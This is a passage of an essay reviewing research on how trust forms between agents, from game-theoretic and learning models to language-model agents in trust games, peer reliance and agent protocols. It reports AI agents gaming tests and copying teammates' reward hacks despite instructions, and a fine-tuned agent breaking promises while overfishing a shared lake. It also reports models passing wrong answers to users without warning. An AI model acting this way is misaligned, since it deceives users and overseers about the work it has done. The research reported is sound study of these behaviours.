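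A buyer that used this method would draw a value above its threshold of 0.6, and so buy, on 40% of its first encounters. After one bad jacket it would still buy 16% of the time, so it would never stop buying from B completely. The simulated trustors learned to send everything when the expected return exceeded the stake and nothing when it didn't. Their early transfers were random experiments, not based on evidence about the trustee or on an optimistic starting value.

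Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding trust*, let both the trustor and the trustee learn. The trustor can keep or send 1 unit of money. If it sends the unit, the trustee receives 3 and either returns half or keeps everything. Two agents play repeatedly and take turns in the two roles. Each keeps a table that estimates the long-run value of every move, given what both did in the previous round, and usually picks the move with the higher estimate. The estimates start as small random numbers, so the agents don't know the payoffs in advance.

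At first the agents learned to distrust. Trustees earned more in the short run by keeping the money, so trustors stopped sending it. After about a hundred rounds, trustees had learned that keeping everything brought no further investment, and they began to favour returning half. Trustors then began to invest after rounds in which the trustee had chosen to return the money, and each change reinforced the other. Eventually trustees nearly always returned half, and trustors refused to invest after a betrayal.

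Trust developed only when agents gave enough weight to both past results and rewards in later rounds. It also required that trustors get back at least what they had sent, and trustees stopped cooperating when they had to return more than about 80%.

*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) concludes from such work that learning can produce trust without outside help such as reputation systems. But the agents in *Decoding trust* had some help. They chose entirely at random for the first 16 rounds and still did so 40% of the time in round 100, so they kept making investments they had learned to avoid. They could also see what a trustee had chosen in rounds when nobody sent it any money, whereas a buyer that refuses to buy from B gets no such information.

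Learning doesn't always lead to trust. In *Payoffs and perception mediate environmental feedback in an N-player trust game*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) simulated 240 investors and 120 trustees with random partners in each round. Successful trust was more common when investments were multiplied by a larger factor, but at high returns it declined as the agents kept learning. In runs of 36,000 rounds, it kept falling in two settings and recovered late in a third. These agents had more help than those of Zheng and colleagues, since investors could see how much they trusted a trustee based on their own past dealings, and trustees were rewarded for improving their reputations. One likely reason for the different result is that an investor met the same trustee only about once in 120 rounds, which fits Axelrod's emphasis on lasting relationships.

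None of these learners trusts anyone by Perret and colleagues' definition, because they observe the result of every investment for free and never have to decide whether to check. The studies show how agents can learn to take a risk on a partner, but not whether they would then stop checking on that partner. Bashir and colleagues come closer to answering that question with their learning agents.

### Earning a partner's trust

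B may not want to wait until buyers learn. Eshaghi Gordji and Berahman (2025), in *The Trust-Building Game*, model what a first mover can do to win a partner over. In each round, the first mover decides whether to send a costly signal of good faith, such as a guarantee or a favour with no immediate return. The partner keeps a trust level between 0 and 1, which changes according to

*T*(next) = *λT* + (1 − *λ*)*s*

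where *s* is 1 if the first mover sent a signal and 0 if it didn't. The number *λ* measures how much weight the partner gives to the past. The partner trusts when *T* is at least some threshold, which is 0.5 in the simulations. In these, partners with *λ* at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 began to trust around rounds 3, 5 and 10.

If B starts from zero and sends a signal in every round, it gains the partner's trust faster, after one, two or seven signals. By the same formula, once *T* has reached 1, B can stop sending signals and the partner will go on trusting it for one, two or seven rounds. A buyer with a long memory therefore takes longer to win over, but B can also exploit it for longer afterwards.

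Eshaghi Gordji and Berahman also state a theorem that the first mover should stop signalling once trust is high enough, because further signals are a needless expense. This conflicts with their own payoffs, which give the first mover nothing in a round without a signal and a profit when it signals and the partner trusts, so it should keep signalling. Their partner also loses nothing by trusting a first mover that sends no signal, so it has no reason to wait for the threshold. The game therefore helps show how trust might accumulate but is a poor guide to when trusting is wise. If B could profit from a trusting buyer without further effort, stopping would be the best policy in the short run, and B would be acting like Han and colleagues' exploiter.

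### What the modeller supplies

These results count against the claim that agents must trust each other before they can interact. Tit for Tat players cooperate while checking every move, and the learning agents begin with random choices. As Taddeo says, trusting agents rely on their partners without checking them only after several rounds of supervised interaction.

A defender of the social account can reply that the modeller has already put a social world in place. The agents share a game with known payoffs and can recognise their partners. Axelrod openly assumes that players recognise one another and remember their earlier dealings, an assumption that fails when a seller can change its name at will. The modeller also chooses who meets whom. In *Inter-role reciprocity in evolutionary trust game on square lattices* (2025), trust collapses when any agent can meet any other, and the main model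 instead places the agents on a grid where each plays with four neighbours.

The objection is weaker when applied to payoffs, because Zheng and colleagues' agents had to discover them, and agents that imitate others only need to see who is doing well.

These models assume that the agents already share a game. Every agent has the same short list of moves, and a check always reveals correctly whether the partner cooperated. Outside the models, if agent B sends agent A an empty box with a valid tracking number, A has to work out what kind of move that was before it can retaliate. Axelrod says that his players don't need words because "their deeds speak for them", but this is true only if the other player can interpret the deeds. In his First World War example, the soldiers who spared the enemy's ration wagons knew what hunger was and what shelling the wagons would mean.

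Garfinkel's players trusted one another to keep to the rules of the game, and could be shocked when a student erased their mark. Simulated agents don't need that trust. An agent can defect, but the code prevents it from making a move that isn't in the program, so its partner doesn't need to expect it to follow the rules. A model of this kind can't test whether shared rules amount to trust, because the agents can never break them.

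The model's design also favours the testing account. Perret and colleagues fixed the number of good rounds that come before trust at three and did not let it evolve, as they acknowledge, so the trusting strategy tests first because they wrote it that way. A rival strategy could skip the opening checks and inspect one round in four from the start. With Han and colleagues' payoffs, over 50 rounds it would gain about 0.56 points relative to the original strategy with each cooperative partner and lose about 2 points against each constant defector. It would therefore do better overall if more than 78% of its partners were cooperative.

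Default trust could therefore replace testing in a population that testing had made mostly honest. Each new agent would then trust strangers before it had dealt with anyone, but only because earlier agents' dealings had gone well. Perret and colleagues suggest that natural selection may similarly have given humans a tendency to trust. If so, trust could come before interaction in each individual's life and still result from interaction in the population's history.

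## How language-model agents treat each other

A designer who builds a buyer on a language model writes instructions in English rather than setting a starting value such as Beta(2, 1). The agent's readiness to pay a stranger comes mostly from the model's training. Researchers can measure this readiness when the agent knows nothing about its partner, and then see how experience changes it.

### The trust game

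Much of this research uses the trust game that Nobandegani and colleagues' simulated agents played. In the usual version, the sender starts with $10, and the money it passes on triples before the partner decides how much to return. If the sender passes on *s* dollars and the partner returns a fraction *f* of the tripled sum, the sender ends up with

10 − *s* + 3*fs*

dollars, so sending money pays only when *f* is above one third. A partner who wants only money and won't meet the sender again returns nothing, and a sender who foresees this sends nothing. Buyer agent A is in a similar position when it pays seller agent B before B ships the jacket.

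People send more than this reasoning suggests. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which senders passed on about half their money and partners returned about 37% of the tripled sum. On those averages, someone who sends $5 gets back $5.55. The profit is so small that knowing how people behave hardly settles how much to send. A sender who doesn't mind risk should send all $10, while a slightly cautious one might send very little.

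In an early study of language models in this game, Xie and colleagues (2024) gave each model an invented human identity and found that the models generally sent money. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) also had ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard play without any identity, and none of the three acted like a purely selfish player. But the data date from the winter of 2023–24, and each request had a chatbot play 30 games against itself, choosing for both players, so the games did not closely resemble an interaction between two agents.

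*Interactive Benchmarks* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the name "Trust Game" for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The name can mislead because both players choose at once, so neither has to go first.

### First moves

In *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) let two copies of a model talk to each other and then asked one of them how much it would invest in the other. They also asked the question without a prior conversation. The table shows the average share of the budget that each model invested without one.

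| Model | Budget of $10 | Budget of $1,000 | Budget of $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79% | 79% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 58% | 42% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75% | 65% | 75% |

If a partner returns the same fraction whatever the stakes, a sender that doesn't mind risk should invest the same share of every budget. Gemini invested a smaller share of larger budgets, which suggests that it either avoids large losses or expects large sums to tempt its partner more. The experiment recorded only the investment, so it can't show whether the partner would have repaid it.

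Building a relationship first had mixed effects. Small talk, or instructions describing a long collaboration, raised Gemini's investments, did little for GPT-4o's, and lowered DeepSeek's when the stakes were high. Telling the investor only that it was talking to another AI was clearly less effective than describing a relationship, and Buyl and colleagues conclude that knowing this alone doesn't increase trust. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) reports similar results. The eight models tested rated their trust in a human above their trust in an algorithm, and rated the algorithm lower still when the researchers called it an "LLM agent".

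Ratings are weak evidence, though. In Buyl and colleagues' experiments, models' stated trust was either weakly or negatively related to their behaviour. Two kinds of behaviour also diverged. The combination of small talk and instructions that did most to make models give in to a partner's argument did least to make them invest, although the argument was word for word the same each time. A's designer therefore can't infer from its caution with money that it will be cautious about what B tells it.

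Newer models differ far more from one another. Affonso tested 25 of them on a trust index, and scores ranged from 0.03 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.5. The human average is about 0.5. Sixteen of the models, mostly cheap ones, played against each other. The nine most capable, including Claude Opus 4.5, played only against simple fixed programs and met each program once per game. The highest score therefore shows how a model treats an unknown player, not how two such models treat each other.

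### How experience changes trust

Ou and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4 and Claude exchanged more points when they expected six rounds than when they expected one, as a player who wanted a lasting partnership would. But the models' reactions to their partners' previous moves looked random. The models in Affonso's study reacted much more systematically. In games of the prisoner's dilemma type, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection, which is close to Tit for Tat. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated, whatever its opponent did. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after a defection (22%) than after cooperation (14%), so an opponent could profit by defecting.

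Models that look alike in earlier rounds behave differently in the last one. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first of ten rounds and more than half the time through the ninth, then never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth. Before the last round, a buyer that had dealt with both would have seen two fairly good records and no sign that one seller would cheat as soon as it had nothing more to lose.

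*When Agents Lie* (2026) tracks trust from round to round in groups of identical models. Among Claude agents, the average trust score rose from 1.00 to 4.19 over ten rounds of a public goods game, where each player gains by letting the others contribute. In a weakest-link game, where the group does only as well as its least generous member and nobody gains by holding back, their score started at 4.93 and stayed there. So the same model can start out wary or confident depending on what its partners stand to gain from cheating. Among Llama agents in a game about splitting a restaurant bill, the score stayed near 1.1, so experience doesn't always build trust.

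Agents can also notice bad conduct without being able to do much about it. For *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of the model Qwen3-32B on thousands of invented documents. One copy was trained on documents claiming that people mostly use AI to exploit others, and another on documents claiming that they mostly use it to help others. The researchers then put one copy at a time with four ordinary Qwen agents, and the group shared a lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents chose their catches in private, saw what everyone had caught and talked about it. The remaining stock then doubled, up to 100 tons.

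Five ordinary agents kept the lake going for the full twelve months in every run. With one agent trained on the exploitative documents, none of 15 groups lasted that long, and they averaged 3.7 months. In one run this agent took 30 tons in the first month, promised to take 10, took 12 twice, apologizing each time, and then took half of the last 30 tons. The other agents had perfect information and objected to each catch, but they could only talk or fish. A's record of B is much more useful because A can stop buying from B.

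### Taking a peer's work unchecked

Games make the risk of depending on another agent obvious. In ordinary work, such as the lightly checked software pipelines of ChatDev and MetaGPT, an agent may depend on another without anything alerting it to this. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* points out that the dependence extends beyond the next agent. If one agent designs a program and another writes the code, a developer who reads only the code also depends on the design. An assumption that was harmless while the agents were discussing the design becomes hard to remove once they have built on it.

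*Maat* (2026), which proposes a system for checking work as it passes between agents, explains why such errors matter. If six agents work in sequence and each is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chain is right about 74% of the time. But agents in a chain aren't independent, since each builds on earlier work. If one agent gets an insurance amount wrong, later agents can turn it into a payout with a full written justification, which makes the mistake harder to see.

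*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with three sources of help (a web search, a program that runs code, and a second language model) whose results had been replaced with plausible errors. For every source, the models adopted the error more than a third of the time on average, and for web search they did so 68% of the time. They often gave up correct answers that they had reached without help. Some questioned the result in their written reasoning, stated the right answer, and then gave the user the wrong one without a warning.

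It would be odd to call that last behaviour trust in Gambetta's sense, because the agent seems to have rated its source poorly and used the answer anyway. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) warns that written reasoning is a poor guide to why a model acts, so the agent may not have rated its source that way. Either way, the habit extends to tools. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) gave agents a graph neural network, a program that classifies items partly by their links to other items, and found that they adopted its output wholesale. More capable models did so more completely, even when they had better options of their own.

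Small models can get almost every problem wrong when all their peers are wrong. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), a model with three billion parameters solved 73% of a set of mathematics problems in the usual setting, but only 5% when both of its peers gave wrong answers. In another setup, accuracy fell from 87% to 49%. A model that ignored its peers would have scored the same whether or not they were wrong.

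Other evidence suggests that models check too much. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested seven models on 324 scenarios. In each one, the model decided three times whether to rely on a partner, check its work, help it or take over. The scenarios stated how the partner behaved and what each option cost, so the researchers could calculate the best choice. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 97% of the scenarios, and the other six models did so in 57% to 82%.

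The most common mistake in one group of scenarios was buying tests that weren't worth their price. In 32 of these scenarios, the best choice was not to test, but the seven models bought 108 of a possible 224 tests. More than half of those tests would have been useless even if free, because no result could have changed the later decisions. In one scenario, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that saved 0.046 on average.

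These results are compatible with those of Yang and colleagues. Chu and Huang gave their models a list of options that included checking, next to a price and a description of how the partner might fail, while Yang and colleagues simply gave their models an answer. The most likely explanation is that many models check only when the task prompts them to consider it, which would mean that their checking depends more on how the task is set up than on any view of the partner. This is a guess, because neither study compares the two setups with the same partner.

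### Learning which peers to believe

Agents that work together repeatedly could learn whom to consult. Chu, Joseph and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult* with groups of six agents answering questions. Each agent received one passage. Two of the passages contained the evidence, and the same two agents always got them, though nobody told the other four. Each agent gave a first answer, then went through three rounds of reading one peer's answer and revising its own.

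A separate program chose which peer each agent read. It learned from 40 questions, then either kept its records for the next 40 or started over without them. When it kept the records, it more often chose peers that held evidence, by 4.9 percentage points for agents running on Qwen3-32B and 4.1 points for those on Gemma-4-31B. But the agents' final answers were not detectably better. The estimated changes on a 100-point scale, −1.3 for Qwen and +0.2 for Gemma, were both within the range of chance.

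The records affected the choice of partner as a testing account would predict, but the agents then failed to benefit from the better answers they read. Sarker and colleagues' negotiating agents had similar trouble using what they knew about the saboteur. Learning was also easier here than in a marketplace, because the program received a score based on the correct answer after every revision, whereas A learns about a jacket only when its owner complains. Because the program did the learning, the experiment doesn't show that language models form such opinions of each other by themselves.

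### Copying a teammate's cheat

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied behavior that looks like misplaced trust. Agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty and rejected correct code. The instructions forbade writing code to fool the tests and required agents to report any task they couldn't complete. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' submissions. When the record showed that a teammate had cheated and the system had accepted the result, 94% of the agents who saw this cheated too, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work.

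These figures are for one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Other OpenAI models and two open models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

This is strong evidence that agents influence each other, because Vaid assigned the records and changed one thing at a time, but it isn't clear evidence that they trust each other. An agent that trusts a teammate depends on the teammate's work without checking it. In a follow-up analysis of the first experiment, every agent that cheated had written its own code. These agents took an idea from a teammate, but they could run the visible tests before submitting to see that it worked.

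Vaid's other experiments suggest that the agents were responding to both permission and example. Some agents had no teammates and read only a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of these, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty team record and no such sentence. Seeing a cheat also increased cheating without permission, since 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing one that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected. Whether the cheater recommended its approach in the team chat made almost no difference, with 53 of 84 agents cheating when it did and 54 of 84 when it did not.

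Trust may partly explain two results. Agents copied a cheat somewhat more often when the record presented it as a teammate's than when it presented the same code as their own earlier attempt (84 of 84 against 72 of 84). When an honest teammate warned in the chat that the test was faulty, cheating fell from 54 to 18 of 84. Those agents may have believed the warning because of who sent it, or the warning may only have reminded them of a rule they already had.

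A further experiment could test whether trust explains the copying. Every agent would see the same code with the same label, attributed either to a teammate with a long record of good work or to one with a poor record. Running the tests would use up part of a limited budget. If agents copied the reliable teammate more and tested its code less, that would be trust in the sense both Gambetta and Taddeo mean. If the teammate's record made no difference, permission and demonstration would explain the copying.

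### What protocols ask of strangers

If models differ this much in how they treat strangers, people who run marketplaces may prefer not to depend on the models' judgement. Protocols for agents offer several substitutes, some of which must be in place before two agents interact, while others develop as they interact.

Agents first need a lasting identity, which lets A recognize B as the agent it met last month but doesn't show how B behaves. Similarly, a signature on a message identifies the sender but doesn't make the message true. *PCM* (2026), a protocol for messages between language-model agents, starts from this weakness: "A lying agent that signs with its own key signs its own lie." A web page or an email can also steer an honest agent into signing and sending a false message.

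*PCM* therefore takes the signing key away from the agent. The agent's calls to outside tools go through a signing service that it can't control and that records what happened. If one agent asks another to refund $120 on an order, it attaches these records to the request. The receiver checks them against keys it stored beforehand and marks each claim as proven, unproven or failed. The receiver still has only the agent's word for anything the agent reports about its own work. In the case of the empty box, B could prove that a carrier had issued a tracking number, but not that the box contained a jacket.

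Signed credentials, such as the portfolio that *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes, describe how B has behaved with other agents. The basic rule of Burgess's promise theory, in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, is that an agent can make promises only about itself, so whoever issues a credential can report what B did but can't promise what B will do. Burgess also argues that the agent receiving an offer makes the final decision and is to blame if it is a bad one, because it was free to refuse or to arrange for another supplier. On that view, A still has to decide whether to accept B's offer, even if B has credentials.

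A deposit can come much closer to replacing trust, but only to the extent that A can prove what went wrong. Suppose B deposits $40, and the marketplace pays it to A if the jacket turns out to be bad. Paying without inspection then yields 15*p* dollars on average, where *p* is the probability of a good jacket, and inspecting first yields 15*p* − 5. Paying without inspection is better whatever *p* is, so A doesn't need an opinion of B. But if A can prove only half of the faults, paying without inspection yields 35*p* − 20, and A should skip the inspection only when *p* is above 0.75. That threshold is lower than the 0.875 that applies without a deposit, but A still has to judge whether B meets it.

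| Mechanism | When it comes into being | What it does for A's trust in B |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting identity | Before the first deal | Nothing directly, but without it no record can build up |
| Signed credentials | After B's dealings with others, before its first deal with A | Supply evidence, if A believes the issuer |
| Deposit | Before the deal | Replaces trust for faults that A can prove |
| Proof attached to a message | During the deal | Replaces trust for the claim it proves |
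| Reputation record | After B's deals | Supplies evidence |

The mechanisms that must exist before a first deal require A to rely on the marketplace to pay out deposits and on the signing service to keep honest records, but they don't require A to trust B. Records and credentials result from interaction, and they are useful because they let A trust B. So agents would have little need to trust each other in a marketplace with complete proofs and full deposits, while good records would lead to a great deal of trust between them.

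### A social stance or a learned estimate

Without such protections, a language-model buyer that pays an unknown seller does so because of something it learned in training. There are two ways to understand this, which roughly match the two accounts of trust.

On one reading, the model has absorbed a social stance. It learned to write from people who mostly give strangers the benefit of the doubt, and it extends the same trust to a new partner much as it says "please". The agent would then bring to a first meeting the background of human social life that the social account requires and that simple programs lacked. On the other reading, the model has used the countless reports of good and bad deals in the same text to estimate how a new partner is likely to behave. It acts on this estimate, which serves as a prior in the sense of the beta model. First-round trust would then result from past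 behaviour, though not from B's.

If a prior explains first-round trust, an agent should send more money when it expects more back. If a stance explains it instead, two agents with the same forecast may still treat a partner differently.

Kumar and colleagues' experiment comes closest to a test, though the partners in its trust games were only descriptions. Training models on documents about how people usually behave changed what the models expected. With no record of the partner, the Qwen copy trained on descriptions of helpful users expected more back than the copy trained on descriptions of exploitative ones, and it sent more to people. Even when only 1% of the training text described users as exploitative, the model endorsed that description 64% of the time, compared with 13% after training on ordinary web text. These results fit well with the view that trust comes before interaction.

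Other results from the same paper don't fit it. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with another model, OLMo, one copy expected $12.60 back if it sent $10, and the other expected $13.20. By those forecasts, both would have profited from sending everything, but the first sent an unfamiliar person $3.40 and the second sent $1.10. The Qwen copies showed a similar gap after seeing ten generous exchanges by a user of AI assistants. Both expected about $15 back, yet one sent about $8.60 and the other $3.70.

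After three exchanges in which a person had returned little, both Qwen copies sent nothing. After ten such exchanges, the copy trained on helpful users sent $4.30, although more evidence of the same kind should have lowered its estimate further. The copy trained on exploitative users sent 8 cents to a person with that record, but $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided how much came back. If it had only been estimating returns, it would have sent the same amount in both cases. Generosity may explain part of the difference, because whatever the device didn't return went to another player. The pattern was only partly the same in OLMo.

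Something besides the forecast therefore affects what models send. A dislike of risk could explain this without any social stance, particularly if a model expects returns as modest as those of human players. Incentives also affected trust from the first round in *When Agents Lie*. Agents started out wary in one game and confident in the other, which they would not have done if they had applied the same friendly stance to everybody.

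Human text may not be the main source of models' first-round trust. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50% to 1.5% over a few generations of OpenAI's small models, while it rose from 8% to 57% among Google's Flash models. Changes in what people have written about trust probably don't explain such large shifts, so quickly and in opposite directions. Affonso suggests that the later stages of training, in which each company rewards the answers it wants, shape how cooperative a model is, though a comparison of finished models can't prove this. If that is right, some first-round trust resembles a prior chosen by the designer, but the designer may not know what it is.

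An experiment to separate the readings would have to vary independently how often strangers prove trustworthy and how trusting them is portrayed, which Kumar and colleagues' documents changed together. Researchers could train four copies of one model, each on a different set of stories about lending, trading and hiring. In two of the sets, 80% of strangers would repay what someone entrusted to them, and in the other two, 40% would. Within each pair, one set would present trusting a stranger as ordinary decency and the other as foolishness, with the same outcomes in both.

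Each copy would then play the trust game with $10 against another live model. If partners who repay return half of the tripled sum, sending everything brings back $12 on average in the more honest world and $6 in the other, so the right decision is different in each. The researchers would also need to measure three other things:

- What the copy expects back. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) describes a way to do this without relying on a single answer, by building a chain of responses that settles on the model's prior.
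- What it sends to a random device with the same odds, when nobody gets the money that the device keeps.
- What it gives away when the partner can't return anything, which measures generosity.

If first-round trust is a prior, the share of honest strangers in the stories should change how much the copies send, and the tone should matter only if it changes what they expect. Telling every copy the true odds should then make them behave alike. If first-round trust is a stance, the tone should change how much the copies send to another agent even when their forecasts and generosity are equal, but not how much they stake on the device. Both effects could occur together, in which case the experiment would measure the size of each.

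Such an experiment would show what training can do, but not what caused the behaviour of the models now on sale. To find that out, researchers would have to train models from scratch on text with either the outcomes of deals or the discussion of how decent people treat strangers removed, and the two are hard to separate in real writing.

A result in favour of the prior would also leave open whether a prior based mostly on how people have treated people is relevant to agents like B. If A uses it to decide whether to pay B, A assumes that a program selling jackets will behave roughly like a human shopkeeper. Affonso's results suggest that whether it does depends on which model B is running.
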